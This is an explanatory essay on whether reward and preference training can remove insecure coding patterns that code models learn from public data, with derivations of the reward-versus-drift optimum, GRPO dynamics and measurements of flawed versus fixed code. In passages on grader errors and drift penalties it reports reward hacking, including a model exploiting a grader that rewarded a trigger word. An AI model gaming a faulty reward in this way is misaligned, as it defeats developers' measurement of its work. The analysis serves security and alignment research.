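# Does training reward better code, and can reward or preference signals undo insecure patterns learned from data?

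## How code models are trained, and why better code might be favoured

Code models, such as those behind GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, are language models that write programs from a description in ordinary language or by continuing existing code. They learn mostly from public code, which contains many security flaws that attackers can exploit even when the program works as intended. The models repeat many of these flaws. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in November 2024 that models frequently produce insecure code under experimental conditions. It also warned of a feedback loop, because the code that models write today may end up in the training data of later ones.

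After a model has learned from public code, developers train it further on scores that people, other models or software give to its answers. If the scoring favours better code, and secure code is better code, this training should reduce the security flaws the model learned from public code. People often confuse two questions about this. The first is whether ordinary rewards, meaning training scores with no term for security, such as a user's rating or a passed test, lead a model to write more secure code as a side effect. The second is whether a reward designed for security does so. Such a reward could work well even if ordinary rewards have no effect.

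### Who or what supplies the score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the tokens so far. In pretraining, developers feed it a vast body of text and code and adjust its parameters, written θ, so that the tokens which really came next become more probable. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the quantity they push up is

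$$P_{\theta}(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts its training text. Nobody judges whether a sentence is true or a program is safe, and each token in a careless tutorial counts as much as one in a hardened library. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) trace many of the later problems of language models to this objective, which puts statistical probability ahead of correctness. Pretraining produces a base model.

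In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate a collection of example answers. The model is still scored on the probability it gives to each token, but now someone has chosen the examples. If that person did not check for security flaws, the model learns to imitate any flaws in the examples too.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer in each pair marked. A person usually chooses the better answer, though developers increasingly use another AI model because people are slow and expensive. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new answers in place of a person. Or they can skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the code model on the pairs themselves to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

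In reinforcement learning, unlike the methods above, the model produces the answers it is trained on. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, by an amount that depends on the score and on how probable the answer was initially. The scorer may be a reward model or an AI judge. For code, it is often a verifier, a program that checks answers mechanically, such as a compiler or test suite. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting version. Without this penalty, the model can learn to produce gibberish that scores well, an extreme case of what researchers call reward hacking.

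Real pipelines mix these stages. The newsletter issue *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models. The team first made more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic tasks. Each went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that rewarded an answer for scoring well relative to other answers to the same request. The team then merged the specialists into one model by having it write its own responses and training it towards what the relevant specialist would have written. A bad habit that survives in the coding specialist can therefore pass into the final model, because the last step trains that model to imitate the specialist.

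Srivastava and Aggarwal give a reason to expect the later stages to do what pretraining did not. Imitation optimises a whole response only indirectly, and only as far as the examples represent the desired quality, whereas a reward can apply to the complete answer. Security depends on the complete program much more than on any single token, so it seems like something a reward could improve.

### One flaw, written two ways

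An insecure pattern is a recurring way of writing code that leaves a known kind of security flaw. The standard list of these flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Number 89 is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. The Python example below illustrates the flaw with two functions that both look up a user by name.

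```python
# Joins strings: open to SQL injection (CWE-89)
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Parameterised query: safe
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Both functions return Alice's record when called with the name `alice`. But if the name comes from a web form, a visitor could type `' OR '1'='1`. The first function pastes this into its query, which becomes `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since one always equals one, the condition holds for every row, and the visitor gets the whole table. The second function sends the query and the name to the database separately, so the database never interprets the name as part of the command. It searches for a user named `' OR '1'='1` and finds no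 match.

A test suite that checks Alice, Bob and a missing user passes both versions. It might catch the flaw by luck if it includes someone called O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks the joined query and raises an error. Many insecure patterns would not be caught even by luck. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) gives an example in which models were asked for a function that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. They wrote the secret key into the source code and used ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext, so patterns in the data show through. Such a function still encrypts and decrypts any ordinary input correctly.

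A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, can catch both flaws. It can recognise the pattern in the first lookup, which joins a variable into a query string, and raise a warning. That warning is false if the name can only come from a fixed list inside the program, because the joined query is then harmless. The analyser may also miss the flaw if the program assembles its query across several files.

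### What "better code" covers

"Better code" can mean several things when people say that training rewards it. Correctness is whether a program gives the intended output for each input. Readability is whether another programmer can follow it, and maintainability is whether they can change it without breaking it. Efficiency is how much time and memory it uses. Security is how it behaves when someone gives it malicious input. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) defines security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability under adversarial conditions, and contrasts it with functional correctness, which the popular benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP measure.

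Progress on these qualities has been uneven. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that success rates on HumanEval rose from single digits to above 95%, but it lists security among the gaps between research benchmarks and practical use.

In the database example, security is mostly compatible with the other qualities. The parameterised lookup is no longer than the joined one, is easier to maintain, and can be faster where the database reuses the prepared query. A reward for general tidiness might well favour it. In password storage, security conflicts with speed. A secure system scrambles passwords with a deliberately slow function, so that a thief who steals the scrambled list must spend a long time on every guess. A reward for speed favours a fast, insecure function. Checks on input length or user permissions also reduce efficiency somewhat, and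 they add lines that a hurried reader may mistake for clutter.

Measurements support the separation between correctness and security, though some are stronger evidence than others. In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues describe a comparison of five models by Siddiq and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the most functionally correct code, while StarCoder, an open model, wrote code with the fewest vulnerabilities. However, code that does less of the task also has fewer places where a flaw can occur. Comparing the same model before and after a change gives stronger evidence. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems across uses of AI for code, does this by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on text that contains no code. The models' programs still worked but became less secure. Hazardous text raised vulnerabilities by 34% in relative terms, more than twice the effect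 of benign text. Further training can therefore unintentionally make a model's code less secure while leaving its correctness unchanged.

### The case for optimism

A security engineer shown the two lookups would readily choose the parameterised one, so a score that reflects informed judgement should favour secure code. The model also doesn't have to learn anything new, because its training data already contains many safe queries alongside the unsafe ones. Later training only has to change which form the model produces by default, and that should take little extra training. This is the strongest case for expecting training to favour secure code, and parts of it have real support.

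The best-supported idea is that models already have the secure forms available. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) first asked code models whether snippets were vulnerable. Even when the prompt described the flaw and included four worked examples, most models did about as well as chance, and larger ones were not reliably better. The researchers then trained a linear probe for each kind of flaw, using roughly 50 to 150 examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary through the space of a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next token. The probes distinguished vulnerable from secure code far more accurately than prompting had, so the models' activations contained a distinction that their answers did not use.

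Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, reached a similar result by subtraction. They assembled pairs of snippets that differ only in security and recorded the activations for both sides. Then they took the difference of the averages,

$$\mathbf{v} = \mu(\mathcal{D}_{+}) - \mu(\mathcal{D}_{-})$$

where $\mu(\mathcal{D}_{+})$ is the mean activation over the secure snippets and $\mu(\mathcal{D}_{-})$ the mean over the insecure ones. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ points in the "more secure" direction. When the researchers compared newly generated tokens with it, they found that the activations often registered a flaw while the model was writing it.

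Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activations along a direction found this way during generation, but only where a probe detected a risk, and they weakened the push as the answer grew longer. Without retraining, this raised the security ratio of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, by 8.9% and its HumanEval score by 2.1%. The result counts against the possibility that such a direction tracks only a by-product of patching, such as an extra check, rather than security itself, but a gain of this size does not rule it out.

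The behaviour of the strongest models shows, without a probe, that they can recognise security flaws. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, as described in Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reports that the model identified nearly all of the flaws in that exercise without human steering. Finding flaws in existing code on request is a different task from writing code without them. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, from Stanford, provides more direct evidence on writing code: 10.1% of programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were flawed when a tool improved the model's standing instructions, compared with 15.8% when the model was simply asked for secure code. Since the weights did not change, the model must already have been able to write the safer programs.

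The same experiments suggest that making a model's code more secure may not take much data or computation. A few dozen examples are enough for a probe, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* studies whether adjusting only a small part of a model can reduce insecure code. The fine-tuning on non-code text in *SoK* is also evidence that security changes easily, but it can get worse as well as better.

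Officials and researchers both see training as a way to make AI-generated code more secure. Richard Horne, head of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, told the RSA Conference in San Francisco in March 2026 that AI coding tools "must be designed and trained from the outset" not to introduce vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* also covers a blog post by his colleague Dave Chismon, who wants models to generate hardened code "out of the box". Melo and colleagues attribute insecure code to the training data, not the models' architecture. Where a model gives the insecure version a higher probability, they recommend contrastive fine-tuning (training on the contrast between good and bad examples), reinforcement learning from human feedback, or DPO.

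Later systems do not rely on ordinary rewards alone, but add a security grader, a tool or model that scores code for security during training. *PurpCode* (2025) first teaches a model explicit security rules and then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a reward model for vulnerabilities. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases its reward on test results and subtracts a penalty whenever Bandit, a static analyser for Python, flags a problem.

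### Three claims to test

Ordinary rewards can undo insecure patterns by themselves only if the reward gap is positive. The reward gap is how much higher secure answers score than insecure answers to the same request, averaged over a large number of requests. A test suite that passes both a secure and an insecure database lookup produces a gap of zero.

The grader also has to detect the difference between secure and insecure code, which a positive gap does not guarantee. A rater who likes long answers with plenty of comments will favour secure code when it happens to be longer, but will also favour an insecure version that has more comments. Changing only the flaw and comparing the scores tests whether the grader responds to it. Security graders need the same test, since a static analyser cannot detect a flaw it has no rule for.

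Finally, the change has to carry over to new requests. A model trained to write parameterised queries in Python might still join strings in PHP, or when it builds operating system commands (the same mistake, classified as CWE-78). Training would then have corrected one case without changing the general habit. Wendlinger and colleagues give some reason to expect broader transfer, because the security directions they extracted from Python, C/C++ and Java also held up in other programming languages. But they were reading and steering activations, and training with a reward that acts only on finished answers may not change the model along the same direction.

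## What theory says a reward can change

A difference in reward between secure and insecure code changes a model less when developers penalise drift from the starting model more heavily. The trade-off between reward and drift has an exact solution, so one can calculate how large a difference would remove an insecure pattern, and what happens to the pattern if the rewards are equal.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

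For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ with score $r(x,y)$, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

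Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. The first term is the average score. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_0$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when $\pi$ favours answers that were rare under $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the trained model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

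Now take one request and ask which probabilities are best. They must add up to one, so the calculation needs a Lagrange multiplier $c$ for that constraint. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which means that for every answer

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and exponentiating gives

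$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Physicists know this as the Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

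Suppose that all secure answers to a request score the same, that all insecure ones score the same, and that the secure ones score higher by a gap $\Delta$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{secure})}{\pi^*(\text{insecure})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{secure})}{\pi_0(\text{insecure})} \times \exp\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

If a model writes the insecure database lookup 90% of the time, the odds of the flaw are nine to one. Reducing that rate to 1% would make the odds one to 99. The odds must therefore fall by a factor of 9 × 99 = 891, whose natural logarithm is about 6.8, so the reward gap must be about 6.8β.

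| Reward gap in favour of secure code | Insecure share, starting from 90% |
|---|---|
| −1β | 96% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1β | 77% |
| 2.2β | 50% |
| 4.4β | 10% |
| 6.8β | 1% |

A gap of zero leaves the share at 90% however small β is. But a modest gap can be enough, because developers often set β low. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematics model, used a value of 0.04. The required gap, 6.8β, is then only 0.27, where a perfect answer earns 1. This figure is rough because the algorithm in that paper also rescales the rewards. The optimist's case therefore requires ordinary rewards to favor security only slightly, provided they do so consistently and for nearly every secure answer.

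*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that even unlimited weight on the reward only selects the best answers among those the starting model could already give, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. This limit probably doesn't matter for most common flaws, since the models can already write the secure version.

### Security has to go with reward within the same request

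Real scores vary among secure answers and among insecure ones, so the hope needs a more general statement. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the weight on reward, and let $s(y)$ be 1 for a secure answer and 0 for an insecure one. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability of each answer changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the current average score. Adding this up over the secure answers gives

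$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[s\,r] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}(s, r)$$

The secure share changes at a rate equal to the covariance of security and reward. If $p$ is the secure share, this covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, which is the average score of secure answers minus the average score of insecure ones. The sign of the gap therefore determines whether the secure share rises or falls. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when half of the answers are secure, 0.09 when 10% are, and about 0.01 when 1% are.

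In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the same result for any trait of an answer and tested it on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several fresh answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the winner agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap in average score predicts whether a trait becomes more or less common. However, picking the best of several answers is simpler than training, and the size of the effect may not carry over to code.

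The covariance between reward and security has to hold among answers to the same request. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one request doesn't change the optimal policy. Models pass more tests on easy tasks, such as reversing a string, which also leave little room for security mistakes. Secure code will therefore seem to earn more reward in published correlations that pool many tasks, but the part of the correlation that comes from task difficulty can't make a model choose a parameterised query over one built by joining strings.

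The covariance can also be negative. Suppose a request asks for a function that accepts file uploads, and the secure versions check the file's name and size. Sometimes a check is too strict and rejects a file that the tests expect to be accepted. If 90% of secure answers and 95% of insecure ones pass the tests, and the starting model writes secure code 10% of the time, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.0045. Rewarding passed tests then makes secure code rarer.

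Rewarding passed tests doesn't make secure code much rarer, though. A pass-or-fail score cannot separate two answers that both pass. With unlimited weight on reward, the model drops the failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their old proportions, and 9.5% of those are secure. Swapping the two pass rates gives 10.5%. The table above does not apply here, because it assumes that all secure answers score alike. So in the idealised theory, rewarding passed tests hardly changes how often code is secure, unless the flaw itself makes programs fail. I think this is a more serious problem for the optimistic view than the chance that the reward makes secure code rarer.

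Graded scores, such as those from a reward model, have no such ceiling, but Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high scores can reverse the direction of change when reward is weighted heavily. Suppose every secure answer scores 0.5 and every insecure answer scores 0.4, except for a slick one-liner, which makes up 1% of the insecure answers and scores 1.0. Secure answers score higher on average, and with β at 1 the insecure share falls from 90% to 89%. Lowering β to 0.05 gives reward more weight, and the insecure share rises above 99.9% because nearly all the probability moves to the one-liner.

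### Learning from eight samples

Nobody can compute the optimum directly, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible program. Developers approach it by sampling. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. With groups of eight, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same request.
2. A grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$.
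4. An update makes every token of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap limits how much one update can change, and the KL penalty applies as before.

If all eight programs pass the tests, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards from that group then don't change the model, even if all eight programs are open to SQL injection. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term still affects the update. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups, keeping only those with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and also omits the KL penalty.

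If a security grader gives 1 to two of the eight answers and 0 to the rest, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two secure answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If only one answer is secure, it gets +2.65. GRPO thus gives rarer successes a larger advantage, but the model has to produce them first. When secure code appears 1% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one secure answer with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, no answer earns the security reward. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which would raise the 7.7% to 47% but requires generating eight times as many answers.

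In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how GRPO behaves over many such rounds. They treat the possible answers to a request as a few recurring solution types, some correct and some not. Learning is fastest when the model succeeds about half the time and very slow when its success rate is near 0% or 100%. A type that the model never samples stays at zero probability, as in the ideal formula.

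Rad and colleagues' analysis departs from the ideal formula in one way that is bad for security. Without a KL penalty, the correct solution types compete with each other, and the type that was most common at the start gradually takes over. Suppose that both database lookups pass the tests, that nine in ten passing answers use the insecure one, and that some other answers fail. Every passing answer gets the same positive advantage, so training reinforces the insecure lookup nine times as often as the secure one. The ideal formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and preserves the nine-to-one ratio. In their model of plain GRPO, the ratio shifts further toward the insecure lookup, even though both lookups earn the same reward. Experiments would have to show how strongly this happens in a real network, where all solution types share the same parameters.

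### When the grader makes mistakes

A security grader has a true positive rate, here the share of secure programs it accepts, and a false positive rate, the share of insecure programs it accepts by mistake. If acceptance earns a reward of $R$ and rejection earns nothing, secure code earns $R$ times the true positive rate on average, and insecure code earns $R$ times the false positive rate. The gap is

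$$\Delta = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,R$$

If a grader accepts 90% of secure programs and 60% of insecure ones, the difference in average reward between them is 30% of what it would be under a perfect grader. There is no difference if the reward comes from a test suite that both kinds of program pass equally often.

Rad and colleagues tested the formula on correctness. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems in groups of eight, and randomly flipped the grader's verdicts. With no flips, accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 12.8% to 20.8%. When the difference between the two rates was 0.7, accuracy reached 18.6%, and at zero it barely rose, to 13.4%. At −0.1, where the grader slightly favoured wrong programs, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. At a difference of 0.3, the model reached 14.6%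 when the grader erred only by accepting wrong programs, and 16.0% when it erred only by rejecting correct ones. If the same holds for security, missed flaws harm training more than false alarms do.

Assuming that a grader's errors are random is optimistic. A static analyser with no rule for a certain flaw misses it every time, and the model can learn to write exactly that flaw. Under the ideal formula, random and consistent errors lead to very different results, even when the grader's measured accuracy is the same. Suppose the grader above is used to train a model that starts at 90% insecure, with a full reward of 1 and β at 0.04. If each verdict is an independent draw, insecure programs receive an average reward of 0.6 and secure ones 0.9, and training cuts the insecure share to 0.5%. If the grader always accepts the same 60% of insecure programs and the same 90% of secure ones, training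 shifts the model toward the accepted programs, and the insecure share falls only to 86%.

Experiments support the distinction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one controlled arithmetic experiment they describe, a grader wrongly rewarded answers that contained the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Real test suites can be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on weak but genuine suites, which still favoured correct programs on average, and wrong programs did not become more common. However, close to half of the reward given to programs that did not meet the intended standard went to programs with real bugs,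 concentrated on particular tasks. An average over all tasks would have hidden this, and could also hide a security flaw that appears only in response to a few kinds of request.

Real security graders are far from perfect. For example, the vulnerability reward model in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* misses about 19% of vulnerable snippets on average. Whether those misses are random or follow a pattern matters at least as much as how many there are.

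### Finite training and requests nobody scored

Training would reach the optimum if it ran long enough and the model could represent any set of probabilities, but actual runs stop earlier. Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps, and by their analysis, training with a grader that keeps half of the gap takes roughly twice as many steps to get equally far. They expected random errors to change only the speed of learning, but Gupta and Joshi add that under a fixed budget or a KL penalty, these errors also lower final accuracy. A small positive gap for security could easily leave most of the insecure pattern in place when the budget runs out.

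The theory can also fail in the other direction, because behaviour can change even when the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the cap on updates amplifies habits the model already had, and another is that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining. A change in the security of a model's code after training on tests is therefore weak evidence that the tests rewarded security. A control run with random rewards would help show whether the change came from the tests' reward signal.

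The formula's largest omission is generalisation. It assumes that training can change the probabilities for one request without affecting the others, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a model cannot reach the ideal optimum, the best reachable solution is the one closest to it in KL divergence. That result still concerns only the requests in training, and the formula gives no prediction for requests that no grader scored.

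Rewarding a model on some tasks can also change how it does on others. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to questions from only two English mathematics collections, and the model improved on every other mathematics benchmark in the evaluation, including Chinese ones. But a right answer meant the same thing on all of these benchmarks, whereas avoiding SQL injection and choosing a safe cipher mode are both security tasks with little else in common. Bad habits can transfer too. If passing tests reinforces building SQL queries by joining strings in the requests that developers score, the habit can spread through the shared parameters to requests they don't score.

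## What models learn from data before any reward is applied

The reward gap needed to remove an insecure pattern depends on how strongly the base model favors that pattern. Researchers can estimate this preference by counting the flaws in code the model writes, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to flawed and fixed versions of the same code. Comparing probabilities has produced far more alarming results, but much of the apparent preference for flawed code comes from how the comparison treats long and short code.

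### Codex and Copilot

In July 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on code from GitHub, and reported that it wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the experiment, which used 158 short problems from HumanEval. Before each problem, the researchers placed three solved examples, either all correct or all containing a subtle bug. The gap between Codex's results with correct and buggy examples grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code narrowed it only slightly. OpenAI's explanation was that Codex continues a prompt in the way that best fits its training data, so careless code leads to more careless code even in a model that can do better. A follow-up, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), put the bug in the code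 the model had to continue, by flipping an operator such as plus to minus.

OpenAI also ran a narrow security test. It asked Codex models to set up encryption and counted an answer as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or AES in ECB mode. Models of every size often chose such settings, and the larger ones were not reliably better. Newer models still have trouble with cryptography. *CIPHER* (2026) tested seven models and found flaws in 56% to 89% of their answers, depending on the model.

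*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, August 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, which ran on a descendant of Codex, more broadly. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs that a careless completion would make vulnerable. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced from them were vulnerable. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary code, because the researchers chose situations that invite mistakes.

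They also tested variations of a single SQL task. In the standard version, 6 of Copilot's 25 suggestions allowed SQL injection. When the file already contained a safe database function, none of 18 did, and when it contained a flawed one, 17 of 18 did. Even a comment about a fixed SQL injection flaw raised the count to 12 of 25. Adding one flawed function raised the odds of a flaw from 6:19 to 17:1, a factor of about 54. By the odds formula, cancelling that increase would take a reward gap of about 4β. These estimates are rough because Copilot lists distinct suggestions rather than random samples, but how often it writes insecure code clearly depends heavily on the surrounding file. A model that writes safe queries in a clean test may go back to unsafe ones in a codebase full of them.

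### Scoring fixes against the flaws they replaced

Melo and colleagues measured the probabilities directly, using only base models so that later tuning could not affect the result. They started with 11,205 security fixes in public projects, kept those that changed one file in one commit and had a CWE number, and dropped flaw types with fewer than 30 examples. This left 2,516 pairs of flawed and fixed code, from 2,422 vulnerabilities of 25 CWE types. They then used six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the CodeLlama, StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder and Mellum families, to score the changed lines and their immediate surroundings before and after each fix.

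For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens, the three measures are

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log P(x)\right)$$

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<i}) \log P(v \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

The first is the log-probability of the whole text, which Melo and colleagues call preference. The second is perplexity, their measure of fluency. A perplexity of 5 means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among five equally likely tokens, so lower values mean more natural code. The third is entropy, where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model concentrates its predictions on a few tokens, which Melo and colleagues treat as confidence.

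The paper calls a model aligned on a pair only if the fixed version does at least as well as the flawed one on all three measures. By that rule, the models are misaligned in about 92% of cases.

| Measure | Pairs in which the fix does better, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 73–76% |
| Entropy | 72–76% |
| Total log-probability | 15–16% |
| All three | 8–9% |

The 92% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a pair counts as misaligned unless the fix scores better than the flaw on all three measures. If a model had no preference and the measures were independent, 87.5% of pairs would still count as misaligned. The real measures are correlated, so the true chance level is lower, but the rule is still very strict. In about 60% of pairs, the fix has better perplexity and entropy and fails only on total probability. The flaw scores better on all three measures in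 only about 14% of pairs.

### Longer code is always less probable

The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on total probability, which falls with every added token. The fixes were longer than the flawed versions by an average of 71 tokens with the StarCoder2 tokenizer and 136 with Mellum's. A flawed passage of 187 tokens with a perplexity of 5 has a log-probability of about −301. A fix 71 tokens longer would need a perplexity of about 3.2 to be equally probable, so it could be much more predictable per token and still be less probable overall.

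Melo and colleagues knew that the measure was sensitive to length but kept it because security fixes often add code, and averaging per token would hide the effect of that added code. To test whether length explained their result, they compared the number of extra tokens in each pair with whether the fix scored better. For CodeLlama-7B the correlation was only −0.078, and they found no significant effect in a regression, so they concluded that length was not the cause.

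That conclusion doesn't follow, because the correlation only shows whether fixes with many extra tokens lose more often than fixes with few. If 50 extra tokens are enough to make a fix lose, then a fix with 500 loses too. When nearly all pairs share this penalty, the correlation is close to zero even though length decided the outcomes.

Length can strongly affect comparisons between flawed and fixed code when one version is consistently longer. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) tested four vulnerability detectors, models trained to estimate how likely a function is to be vulnerable, on pairs in which the fix was longer. The detectors gave the flawed version the higher vulnerability score in only 12% to 28% of pairs. Padding the flawed version with harmless comments until it was the longer one raised that share to between 59% and 91%. Padding wouldn't work in a test that compares the total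 probability a model assigns to each version, because added text automatically lowers that probability. Such a test could use pairs of equal length instead.

The closest thing to such a test is a study of ordinary bugs. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied 16,899 single-statement mistakes in Java projects. The fix was longer than the bug in only slightly more than half of the pairs. They also checked which versions appeared in The Stack v2, the public collection of code on which StarCoder2 was trained. For StarCoder2-7B, one of the models in the Melo study, the fix had the lower perplexity in 57% of pairs when neither version was in the training data, 51% when both were, 62% when only the fix was, and 44% when only the bug was. On short edits, then, the tendency to favor the fix is slight and varies with which versions were in the training data.

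The training data contains outdated code. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) traced the history of files in The Stack v2, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite a finding that 17% of them had a newer version elsewhere. About 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes, so roughly 3% of the files contained a bug that someone had already fixed.

Although the perplexities were nearly equal, when Al-Kaswan and colleagues had the models complete the code, the result matched the original bug much more often than the fix, whichever version had been in the training data. This may be partly because every pair in such a dataset comes from a place where a programmer did make the mistake, so the mistake is a natural thing to write there. Places where the programmer got it right the first time are left out. The pairs in the Melo study were selected the same way, so a model that imitated human programmers perfectly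 would look biased towards flaws on both datasets.

### An example of equal length

One pair that Melo and colleagues print happens to avoid the length problem. It comes from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and involves a flaw that let a program write past the end of a block of memory (CWE-120). The flawed code handled one kind of array and returned before checking the number of dimensions. The fix moves the check to the top. Both versions contain the same lines, and the published perplexities imply about 187 tokens for each.

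DeepSeek-Coder assigned the flawed version a log-probability of −300.22 and the fixed version −305.13. The difference is 4.91, so the flawed version is about $e^{4.91}$, or 136, times as likely. Spread over 187 tokens, that is an advantage of less than 3% per token. If these were the only two possible answers, a reward gap of 4.91β in favor of the fixed version would make them equally likely. Making the fixed version 99 times as likely as the flawed one would take a gap of about 9.5β, or 0.38 when β is 0.04. A security grader that gives one point for a secure answer would easily exceed that.

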